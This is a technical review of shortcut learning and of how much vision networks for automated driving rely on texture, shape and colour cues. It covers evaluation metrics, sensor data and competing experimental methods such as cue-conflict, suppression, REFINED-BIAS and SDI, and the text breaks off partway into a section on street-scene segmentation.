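# Shortcut and cue reliance in perception models for automated driving

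## Cues, shortcuts and the sensors of an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle relies on perception software to determine where the drivable surface ends, what is standing on it and how far away each object is. Neural networks now do most of this work. They learn to recognise pedestrians from examples rather than from a written description. Engineers collect recordings in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network until its output agrees with the marks. The pedestrians in the recordings have heads and legs, but most also stand on a pavement, at a certain height in the image, perhaps with a shop front behind them. The procedure rewards only agreement with the marks, so the network can use any of these features to produce the right answer.

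A cue is a property of the sensor data from which a network can infer its output. Some cues hold wherever the vehicle may go, but others hold only in the streets where the engineers recorded their data. A network that depends on these local cues can score well in every test its developers run and still fail to detect a person in the road. The network's output does not show which cue it used, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

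### Tasks and scores

Most of those experiments concern semantic segmentation, object detection or depth estimation. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image or every point of a 3D measurement, without separating one person from the next. In object detection, it outputs a box for each object, with a class and a confidence. The detection task in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, requires three-dimensional boxes and each object's velocity and state, such as sitting or standing. Depth estimation produces a distance for every pixel. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) describes similar output from the driving simulator CARLA, whose depth images store the distance to the object at each pixel.

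A scene with four pedestrians can illustrate the usual scores for segmentation and detection. Three are close and cover 950 pixels in total, and the fourth is far away and covers 50. A segmentation network labels the three near pedestrians perfectly, misses the distant one, and labels 100 pixels of a signpost as person. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their union. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a benchmark of street images, expresses this as TP / (TP + FP + FN). For a given class, TP counts the pixels that the network labels correctly, FP counts those it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN counts those it misses. In this scene, the IoU for the person class is 950 / (950 + 100 + 50), or 0.86. The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU.

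Suppose a detector makes the same mistakes. It returns four boxes, which contain, from most to least confident, a near pedestrian, another near pedestrian, the signpost and the third near pedestrian. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of pedestrians found so far. Precision is 1 at a recall of 0.25, 1 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 0.75. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, so precision at a recall of 1 counts as zero. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these four precision values, 0.69, and mAP is the mean of AP over classes.

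Missing the distant pedestrian lowers AP much more than IoU. If both networks had found that person, IoU would have risen only from 0.86 to 0.91, while AP would have risen from 0.69 to 0.89, with the extra box ranked last. IoU changes less because it counts pixels over the whole test set, and distant people cover few pixels. The Cityscapes benchmark therefore adds an IoU variant for traffic participants that works at the level of individual objects. AP also depends on the rule for when a box counts as a match. Many benchmarks require a minimum IoU between the predicted and the true box. Caesar and colleagues instead use the distance between the two centres on the ground, because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight misplacement reduces the overlap to zero. They average AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

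### What the three sensors record

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. Each of the six cameras on the nuScenes cars takes twelve images a second, at 1,600 by 900 pixels. The images show edges, colours and surface patterns in fine detail, but they do not record distance, so a network has to infer it. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that darkness and glare degrade the image.

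A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025) describes the output as a point cloud, a set of points that each have three coordinates and an intensity. Intensity is the strength of the returned pulse, and it depends on distance, angle and the sensor itself as well as on the surface. The lidar in nuScenes has 32 beams, measures up to 1.4 million points a second and is accurate to about two centimetres within its range of 70 metres. Coverage thins quickly with distance. Caesar and colleagues count up to 12,000 points on an object three metres away and up to 100 on one at 80 metres. Lidar does not record colour, so a painted pattern appears only to the extent that it changes the intensity.

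Automotive radar transmits chirps, radio signals of steadily rising frequency, and analyses the echoes. *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes the usual chain of Fourier transforms, in which one within each chirp gives range, one across successive chirps gives Doppler velocity (speed towards or away from the sensor), and a comparison across the antennas gives the angle. Software then turns the strong peaks into a point cloud, so weak echoes never reach a network that works on points. A pedestrian walking straight across the vehicle's path produces almost no Doppler velocity, because they are moving neither towards the vehicle nor away from it. Many radars also report the radar cross section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects. According to Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, it varies with material, geometry, pose and angle of incidence.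 Radar points are also far sparser than lidar points. Wu and colleagues warn that antenna layout, thresholds and the manufacturer's own processing all alter the data, and that an algorithm may learn one device's processing pipeline rather than anything general about radar.

### Reliance and preference

The cues in dispute for camera images are mostly texture, shape, colour and context. Texture is the repeated fine pattern of a surface. Shape is the object's geometry, both its overall outline (global shape) and its distinctive parts (local shape). Context is the rest of the scene, including other objects and the background.

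Saying that a network "uses" one of these cues can mean two things, which Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Feature reliance is how much performance on ordinary inputs falls when the experimenter removes a cue. Cue preference is which cue decides the output when two cues point to different answers. For example, a network may still recognise a stop sign in a grey image from the octagon and the lettering, in which case its reliance on colour is low. If the octagon is printed in the blue of a parking sign, the same network may still follow the colour. Burgert and colleagues attribute such cases to salience, meaning that a cue can decide a conflict because it stands out, even if ordinary performance doesn't depend on it. A network can also rely on a cue for ordinary performance but not follow it in a conflict. The long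 argument over whether image classifiers depend on texture is partly about which of these two quantities an experiment measured.

Neither quantity amounts to a fault. Strong reliance on a pedestrian's outline is presumably what most engineers hope for.

### The 2020 account of shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, such as those in the real world. Most later work on shortcuts starts from this definition.

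Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but does no better than random guessing when the arrangement no longer holds, because it learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules fit the training images equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the data indicates that shape is the intended rule. The design of the network also matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

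Developers usually split a dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so both follow the same distribution. Such a test exposes rules that merely memorise the training examples. It cannot distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut, because whatever made the shortcut work in training is also present in the test data. The two rules produce different results only under a domain shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the network later receives.

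*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why a network may learn a shortcut instead of a better rule. Training tends to find the easier rule first, and the task of matching images to labels does not forbid it. The shortcut can even predict better on the available data when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. This could happen in a street, where clothing, pose and parked cars keep changing a pedestrian's outline while the paving slabs look much the same from one block to the next.

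The definition does not specify which testing conditions count. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that in 126 of them, researchers object to a correlation because it does not generalise. Yet researchers rarely specify the conditions to which it should generalise, and no rule generalises to all conditions. The relevant conditions are better defined for driving than for most applications, because a vehicle has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic for which its maker intends it. A shortcut is then a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails somewhere inside that domain.

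### An invented example

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 pedestrians, 950 stand on pavements and 50 are in the carriageway. A detector trained on this set learns to fire only for upright figures on pavements, and it finds 95% of the pedestrians. It also finds 95% in a test set of the same size, drawn in the same way from the same streets. The equal scores are evidence against mere memorisation of the training images, which would lead to worse results on new ones. But the detector misses everyone in the carriageway, where a vehicle is most likely to hit them.

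A second hypothetical detector responds to the figure wherever it stands, but misses about one in twenty figures for unrelated reasons, such as poor light.

| Detector | Found on pavements (of 950) | Found in the carriageway (of 50) | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a pavement | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Needs only a figure | 903 | 47 | 95% |

The overall rate is 0.95 × (rate on pavements) + 0.05 × (rate in the carriageway). The two separate rates cannot be worked out from the overall rate alone, and a larger test set drawn in the same way only makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise.

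Splitting the result by an attribute reveals the zero out of 50. An attribute is a property that people can name and label, such as clothing, pose, time of day or, here, the surface under a person's feet. The nuScenes dataset includes labels for visibility, activity and pose. The split does not by itself establish the cause, because people in the carriageway may also be farther away, half hidden behind parked cars, or out mostly at night, and a detector that struggled with any of these would show a similar gap.

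An intervention, which is a controlled change to one property of the input to see whether the output changes, distinguishes the two detectors. Suppose a tester takes pedestrians that each detector finds on the pavement and moves the same figures, at the same size and in the same light, into the carriageway. The first detector's detection rate drops from 100% to zero, while the second's stays about the same. A careful tester also moves some figures to another stretch of pavement, to check whether the detector is reacting to traces of editing. Bell and Wang observe that a network learns from correlations alone because its training data are a static snapshot in which nobody can intervene. Someone testing the finished network can intervene because they control its input. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that all such methods require enough knowledge of the domain to guess which property to change.

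In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) report a real case of the same form in robotics. They trained a robot's control network on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a different instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. They trace this to a dependence in the training data between the factors that matter to the task, u, and those that do not, v. A shortcut is possible whenever p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v) in that data, because v then carries information about the answer.

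### Priors, noise and missing examples

The pavement can be a useful cue for a detector. Caesar and colleagues recommend maps as an aid to perception because one expects cars on the road and not on the pavement or inside a building. Such knowledge is a useful prior. A detector with a sensible prior might require slightly clearer evidence before it reports a person in the road, and still report one when the evidence is clear. A correlation can also be useful without being causal. In Bell and Wang's example, tides and moonlight don't cause each other, but the moon's phase drives both. A model could therefore predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

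*Navigating Shortcuts* uses a different criterion. It calls a correlation spurious when the feature is not relevant to the intended task, and any model that bases its decisions on such a feature takes a shortcut, even if it has not failed yet. This criterion can flag a suspect rule before an accident reveals it. But the survey acknowledges that relevance depends on the task, and for a vehicle it is hard to say that the road surface is irrelevant to where people are. The workable test is whether the rule holds in the conditions in which the vehicle must operate. The invented detector fails this test because people do cross roads.

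Sensitivity to noise differs from reliance on shortcuts, since grain in a night image or blur from a wet lens can lower a score even if no correlation in the training data was misleading. The two weaknesses may overlap, however. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that small disturbances do so much damage partly because they disrupt patterns the network had wrongly learned to depend on. An experiment can still distinguish them, because noise impairs the figure-based detector on every surface, while changing the surface in a noise-free image impairs only the detector that needs a pavement.

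A plain lack of training examples is harder to separate, because it often accompanies a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe each input x as a set of core features c that belong to the class, plus attributes a that do not, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of class y as

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

A shortcut enters through the middle factor, which exceeds 1 when an attribute is more common with one class than in general, and then raises the model's confidence in that class. Scarcity can affect the same factor without such a correlation, when an attribute is rare among the examples of a class, or it can affect P(y), when the whole class is rare. An attribute may also be missing from training altogether. Real datasets mix these conditions. Waterbirds, a standard test in which a bird's background correlates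 with its type, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show the rarest combination of bird and background. Yang and colleagues list it under both correlation and imbalance. The invented street data also combine the two, with only 50 people in the carriageway.

Moving the same figure between the pavement and the road also helps show whether a detector misses wheelchair users because it was trained on too few examples. If so, it will miss them in both places. If it detects a figure in one place but misses the identical figure in the other, unfamiliar appearance cannot be the reason. The distinction matters in practice because, when Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms, existing remedies made models more robust to some of these conditions but not to others.

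## Measuring reliance on texture and shape in image classifiers

A pedestrian can be moved from the pavement to the road without changing the figure, but separating the figure's outline from its surface is harder because every ordinary photograph shows both. Researchers developed methods for this using image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole photograph. Nearly all of this work uses ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and most of it concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs).

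In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) reported that these networks classify images mainly by texture, whereas people classify them by shape. Many later studies started from this finding. Since 2025, three groups have re-examined it with other tests, and their conclusions differ.

### The cue-conflict test

One network classified ImageNet photographs using only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70% of the photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN. This was one of the results that did not fit the usual account in 2018, which was that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

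Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks and people on black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse, but their training data contained no such images, so the cause could have been domain shift rather than poor shape recognition. The researchers therefore wanted images that still resembled photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds (ten for each of 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle) and 48 texture images (three per category). Texture images for animals were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed the same object repeated many times, such as rows of bottles. Only images that all four networks classified correctly were kept, so that later errors could not be due to source images the networks failed to recognise.

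They then combined the images by style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to measure how strongly the network's filters respond at each position in the object photograph, and which filters tend to respond together in the texture image, regardless of position. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both sets of measurements. This produced 1,280 conflict images, 80 per category. The best-known one has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 assigned "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the original photograph. For the conflict image, it assigned "Indian elephant" 64%, and its top three classes included no kind of cat.

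Ten people classified the same images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and the participant then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right answer. For the networks, the experimenters mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories. The score is

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers).

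People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture, and such answers are common. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the experiment in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, and the other 40% of the images did not count. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

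They also showed that the preference could be changed. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data rather than the architecture, and suggested that texture might be a shortcut. The new network also handled most kinds of image distortion better than one trained on the original photographs, but not blur.

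The benefit for object detection is less clear. A detector built on the network trained only on repainted images reached an mAP of 70.6% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, compared with 70.7% for one built on the ordinary network. Detection improved to 75.1% only with a network trained on both repainted and ordinary images and then again on ordinary ones, so strong shape bias alone did not produce the gain.

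### How training changes the score

Hermann and colleagues investigated why CNNs tend to classify by texture. They first trained CNNs on conflict images, using either the shape or the texture as the label. The clearest comparison used large letters (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the CNN architecture does not prevent classification by shape.

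Engineers usually train a network on a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of its area and is enlarged to full size. The crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but still shows plenty of its texture, such as fur or metal. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Altering the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. With random colour distortion, blur and noise, shape bias reached 36.1%. It rose to 48.7% when each crop had to cover at least 64% of the photograph, and to 62.2% with more frequent distortion and longer training. That last network relied more on shape than on texture without being trained on repainted images, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

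Changing the architecture made less difference. Replacing every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention, a mechanism that weights nearby positions by their content, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

To examine what the networks computed internally, Hermann and colleagues also froze a trained ResNet-50 and fitted a simple linear classifier to the activations of one of its last layers. The classifier identified the shape in 66% of conflict images and the texture in 81%, compared with 6% for guessing. In AlexNet, an older CNN, shape was easier to recover than texture. These networks had information about shape but mostly did not use it in their answers. The cue-conflict score therefore describes the final decision and is weak evidence of what the network could detect.

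### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues objected to several features of the 2018 design. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture covers far more of the image than shape does. The transferred texture also includes colour and pieces of outline. The response icons shown to human participants were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to choose by shape.

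Their alternative measures reliance directly by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much of the original accuracy remains. They applied it to 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted shape with patch shuffle, which cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces at random. On their 224-pixel-wide images, a 3-by-3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts, such as a wheel or an ear, intact. A 6-by-6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide and cuts through the parts as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while largely preserving strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to grey.

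The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. The twenty participants chose from written category names instead of icons.

| Observer or network | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
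| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the patches cut through parts of objects than when the filter smoothed their surfaces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 result may have reflected this because style transfer copies pieces of shape along with surface texture. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained, but EfficientNet, another CNN with an advanced training recipe, retained only 24%.

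For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, classification depended more on local shape than on texture, so a few odd classes do not explain the pattern. Exceptions with unusually low dependence on local shape included corn, zebra and stone wall, whose surfaces are distinctive enough to identify them.

Patch shuffle disrupts shape, but it also adds a grid of false edges. To control for this, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8-by-8 grid, ResNet-50 retained 54% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7% with actual shuffling. The borders alone therefore removed almost half of its accuracy, though shuffling removed much more. ConvNeXtV2 retained 91% with the borders and 35% with shuffling, so the borders affected it much less.

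The two operators also differed in how much they removed. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while patch shuffle with a 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Local shape might therefore look more important partly because the experiment removed more of it.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

A suppression test does not need special hybrid images, so it works on any set of labelled images. Burgert and colleagues applied it to 15 datasets, five each of ordinary photographs, medical images and high-resolution remote sensing images, which show the ground from above. They used the ResNet-50 architecture for all of them.

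Datasets with few classes are easier to guess, so they rescaled the scores:

relative accuracy = (accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

With two equally likely classes, for example, chance is 50%. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% then has a relative accuracy of (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.5.

On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance the most, while smoothing the texture or removing colour had little effect. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour caused a large drop, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. On the aerial images, smoothing the texture hurt performance on all five datasets, and removing colour also hurt it considerably. Burgert and colleagues point out that many aerial classes, such as fields and residential areas, consist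 of a repeated pattern and have no characteristic outline.

Networks for aerial images that started from ImageNet weights relied somewhat more on shape than those that started from random weights, and they lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was suppressed.

These differences make it risky to apply a finding about photographs of single objects to street images. These contain asphalt and foliage, which resemble the aerial classes, and cars and cyclists, which resemble ImageNet objects, so segmentation networks need their own cue tests.

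### The objections to cue conflict in 2026

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues keep the 2018 test's aim of comparing shape with texture but reject its method.

One objection is that the cues are not fully separated. If a conflict image conveys shape faithfully, networks should recognise the same classes from its shape as from silhouettes and edge drawings. Kim and colleagues found that recognition by shape in conflict images correlated with recognition of edge drawings but not of silhouettes, so the images convey parts of the contour better than the whole outline. Recognition of the supposed texture also correlated with recognition of pure shapes, which suggests that the textures still contain some shape.

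Shape and texture are also unequally visible in conflict images, because style transfer can't control how much of each ends up in the image. In one example, elephant-skin texture completely hides a keyboard. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture in such images, participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. A network that follows the more visible cue in these images doesn't necessarily rely more on that type of cue in general.

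Their third objection is to the restricted set of labels. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third for an image, a test that allows only cat and dog records that the network recognised a cat. With all 1,000 labels available, the CNNs in their comparison correctly identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the labels raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

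Finally, shape bias is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures has the same shape bias, although it recognises ten times as many of each. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, without becoming any better at recognising shapes.

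### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each test image shows only one cue. To make a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the boundary, and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

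The scoring uses the network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label is in position r, the image scores 1/r, and the average over all the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity. Three images with the correct label in first, second and fourth place would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way, and texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

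An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.56 and a texture sensitivity of 0.57. Kim and colleagues report its texture preference as 0.49 (the two sensitivities give 0.50), so by this measure the network has almost no preference between texture and shape. In the cue-conflict test, its texture preference is 0.77.

The network restricted to 9-by-9-pixel patches cannot detect an outline, so it should score low on shape if the measure works. Its shape sensitivity is only 0.05, while its texture sensitivity is 0.72.

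Reporting the sensitivities separately also changes how some training methods look. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with tiny changes designed to mislead it. The strongest version tested raised ResNet-50's cue-conflict shape bias from 22% to 74% but lowered its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS from 0.56 to 0.43. The network that improved object detection in 2018 had a cue-conflict shape bias of 23%, almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's, but a higher shape sensitivity of 0.68. If better use of shape did help the detector, the cue-conflict score did not reflect it.

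The images in REFINED-BIAS contain no conflict between shape and texture, so its "preference" compares two separate abilities and does not show which cue would determine the output if they disagreed. It also measures the two abilities on different objects. For example, the shape score may depend on clocks and the texture score on strawberries. Its white contours on black are unlike ImageNet images, which brings back some of the domain shift that Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid.

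The test's results also depend on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues repeated it with categories that lacked a distinctive shape or texture, training methods meant to encourage shape no longer produced a significant change in preference. This matters for driving because many objects in a street have less distinctive shapes and textures than, for example, a cheetah. Kim and colleagues also defend the test partly on the grounds that it shows shape preference rising after such training, which assumes that the training works as intended.

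### The damage done by suppression

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, July 2026) accepts that suppression measures reliance but disputes the comparison between cues. The drop in accuracy depends on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the operator destroys. If shuffling destroys more information than smoothing, a network may lose more accuracy under shuffling even if it relies more on texture.

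Measuring how much edges or fine detail change does not solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues shifted an image sideways by five pixels, the standard measures of shape preservation fell sharply, although the object was as recognisable as before. They wanted to know instead how much harder each operator made it to tell the categories apart.

Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates this without a neural network. They describe each image by wavelet coefficients, which record coarse and fine variation in 21 overlapping regions. Standard statistical methods, fitted to the unaltered images, then reduce the coefficients to at most 15 numbers that keep the 16 categories as far apart as possible. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a space, and they place altered images in the same space without refitting.

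The quantity J compares the distance between categories with the spread inside them:

J = S_B / (S_W + ε)

S_B = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖²

Here z_i is the point for image i, μ_k is the mean of category k, n_k is the number of images in that category, and μ is the mean of all images. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. J is large when each category forms a tight cluster far from the others. The index is

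SDI = 1 − J(condition) / J(clean),

so an operator that leaves the categories as separable as before has an SDI of 0, and the value approaches 1 as the separation disappears.

As an invented example, suppose two cats lie at positions 1 and 3 on a line, and two cars at 7 and 9. The category means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. S_B is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3² = 36 and S_W is 4, so J is 9 if ε is ignored. Blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the cars to 6 and 8. S_B falls to 16 and S_W stays at 4, so J falls to 4 and SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

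Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracy where the SDI values were similar. All five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost a larger share of their accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. This suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

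Most of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues could come from a change of operator rather than from the index. Before their pilot, Jiang and colleagues had replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion, because shuffling creates false edges and mixes objects with their backgrounds. The pilot used one fixed strength for each operator, without any matching, and four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion, with EfficientNet the only exception. ResNet-50 retained 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The matched comparison does not include patch shuffle, so it cannot show whether the 2025 result would survive calibration.

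Gaussian blur also removes some shape information along with texture. At the strength used in the pilot, it reduced one of the two measures of shape preservation to 57% of its original value. Burgert and colleagues found that their bilateral filter preserved edges better. Some of the accuracy that CNNs lost under blur may therefore have depended on fine contours rather than texture.

The SDI depends on handcrafted features, and a CNN may use information that wavelet coefficients barely capture. If blur destroys more of that information than bending does, blurred and bent images with the same SDI will affect the network unequally. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the reference space to the same 800 clean images from which they computed J(clean). This may exaggerate how separable the clean images are, and different operators might reduce that excess at different rates. Three other measures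 of separability gave broadly similar trends, which supports the choice of formula more than the choice of features. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operators, models, dataset and feature space they used.

### What "texture-biased" leaves out

All of these experiments use ResNet-50, although the training and exact weights differ. The ResNet-50 results look contradictory if each is read as a measure of "texture bias".

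| Test | What the network receives | What the score measures | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | The shape of one class with the texture of another | Which cue determines the output | 22% shape, 78% texture |
| Suppression (2025) | A photograph with one cue weakened | Accuracy that remains | 28% without local shape, 80% with weakened texture |
| REFINED-BIAS | Contours alone or texture alone | How highly the correct label ranks | 0.56 for shape, 0.57 for texture |
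| Suppression at matched SDI | A blurred or distorted photograph | Accuracy that remains at similar estimated damage | Lower under blur |

The cue-conflict and REFINED-BIAS results are compatible, because a network can recognise contours and textures equally well in isolation and still classify a hybrid image by its texture when the texture covers most of the image. The 2025 suppression result is also compatible with the cue-conflict results, since suppression tests measure reliance and cue-conflict tests measure preference. The two suppression tests do conflict, because both are meant to measure reliance but they support opposite conclusions. Applying patch shuffle, grid distortion and both smoothing filters to the same networks at matched levels of damage would help to settle the disagreement.

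Which quantity matters depends on the failure. A van covered in a photograph of a forest presents a detector with a real conflict between shape and texture cues. Rain on the lens smears fine detail, so it is closer to a suppression test. An engineer who knows only that a network is "texture-biased" cannot predict how it will perform in either case, so the label is also of limited use for choosing which attributes to audit.

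Some of the dispute arises because papers define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so rows of bottles count as a bottle texture even though each bottle has an outline. Kim and colleagues reserve "shape" for structure that does not repeat across the object. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape, and their 6-by-6 shuffle cuts through any part wider than about 37 pixels. The spokes of a bicycle wheel could be texture under one of these definitions and local shape under another, so the same network, recognising bicycles by their spokes, could be classed as relying on either texture or shape.

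## Texture, shape and colour in street-scene segmentation

Tests for image classifiers rely on each photograph having one correct label. A street photograph may contain road, sky, parked cars and a cyclist, and a segmentation network must label every pixel. This makes cue conflict hard to set up, because a single foreign texture would conflict with many shapes at once. Patch shuffling is even harder to adapt. If an experimenter rearranges the pieces of a street image but leaves the labels in place, the labels no longer match the pixels. If the labels move with the pieces, road may end up above sky, and a lower score may reflect the disrupted scene layout as much as the broken outlines.

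Researchers have therefore built separate tests for segmentation. Much of this work comes from overlapping teams at the University of Wuppertal and uses the same smoothing method, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

### Separating the cues in a street image

The smoothing method is edge-enhancing diffusion, which Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, adapted for neural networks. It treats brightness like heat that spreads from pixel to pixel, freely along an edge but hardly at all across one. For a grey image f, the processed image u changes over time according to

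∂u/∂t = ∇ᵀ [ g(∇u_σ ∇u_σᵀ) ∇u ], starting from u = f

g(s) = 1 / √(1 + s/κ²)

Here ∇u is the local change in brightness, and u_σ is a slightly blurred copy of u that makes edges easier to locate. The constant κ sets how large a change must be to block smoothing. Brightness always spreads along an edge at a rate of 1, and across it at a rate of g(|∇u_σ|²). Where the change is a tenth of κ, the rate across is 1/√1.01, or 0.995, so the surface smooths out in every direction. Where the change is ten times κ, the rate is 1/√101, or about 0.1, and the edge is preserved. After several thousand steps, the pattern of a brick wall has mostly gone but its outline remains. Unlike style transfer, the procedure uses no trained network.

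In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) used several methods to separate the cues in a dataset. One was diffusion, which keeps shape and colour. To isolate shape, they used an edge detector to turn each photograph into a contour map. To isolate colour, they left the photographs unchanged and limited the network's filters to one pixel each, so that it must label each pixel from that pixel's colour values alone.

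To isolate texture, the team cut out the labelled regions of each class and stitched overlapping pieces into a mosaic, so one mosaic contained only road surface and another only foliage. They then scattered random points over an empty image and assigned every pixel to its nearest point, which divided the image into polygons called Voronoi cells. They gave each cell a random class and filled it with a piece of that class's mosaic. A network trained on these images has to segment them by surface pattern, because a cell's outline is unrelated to its class.

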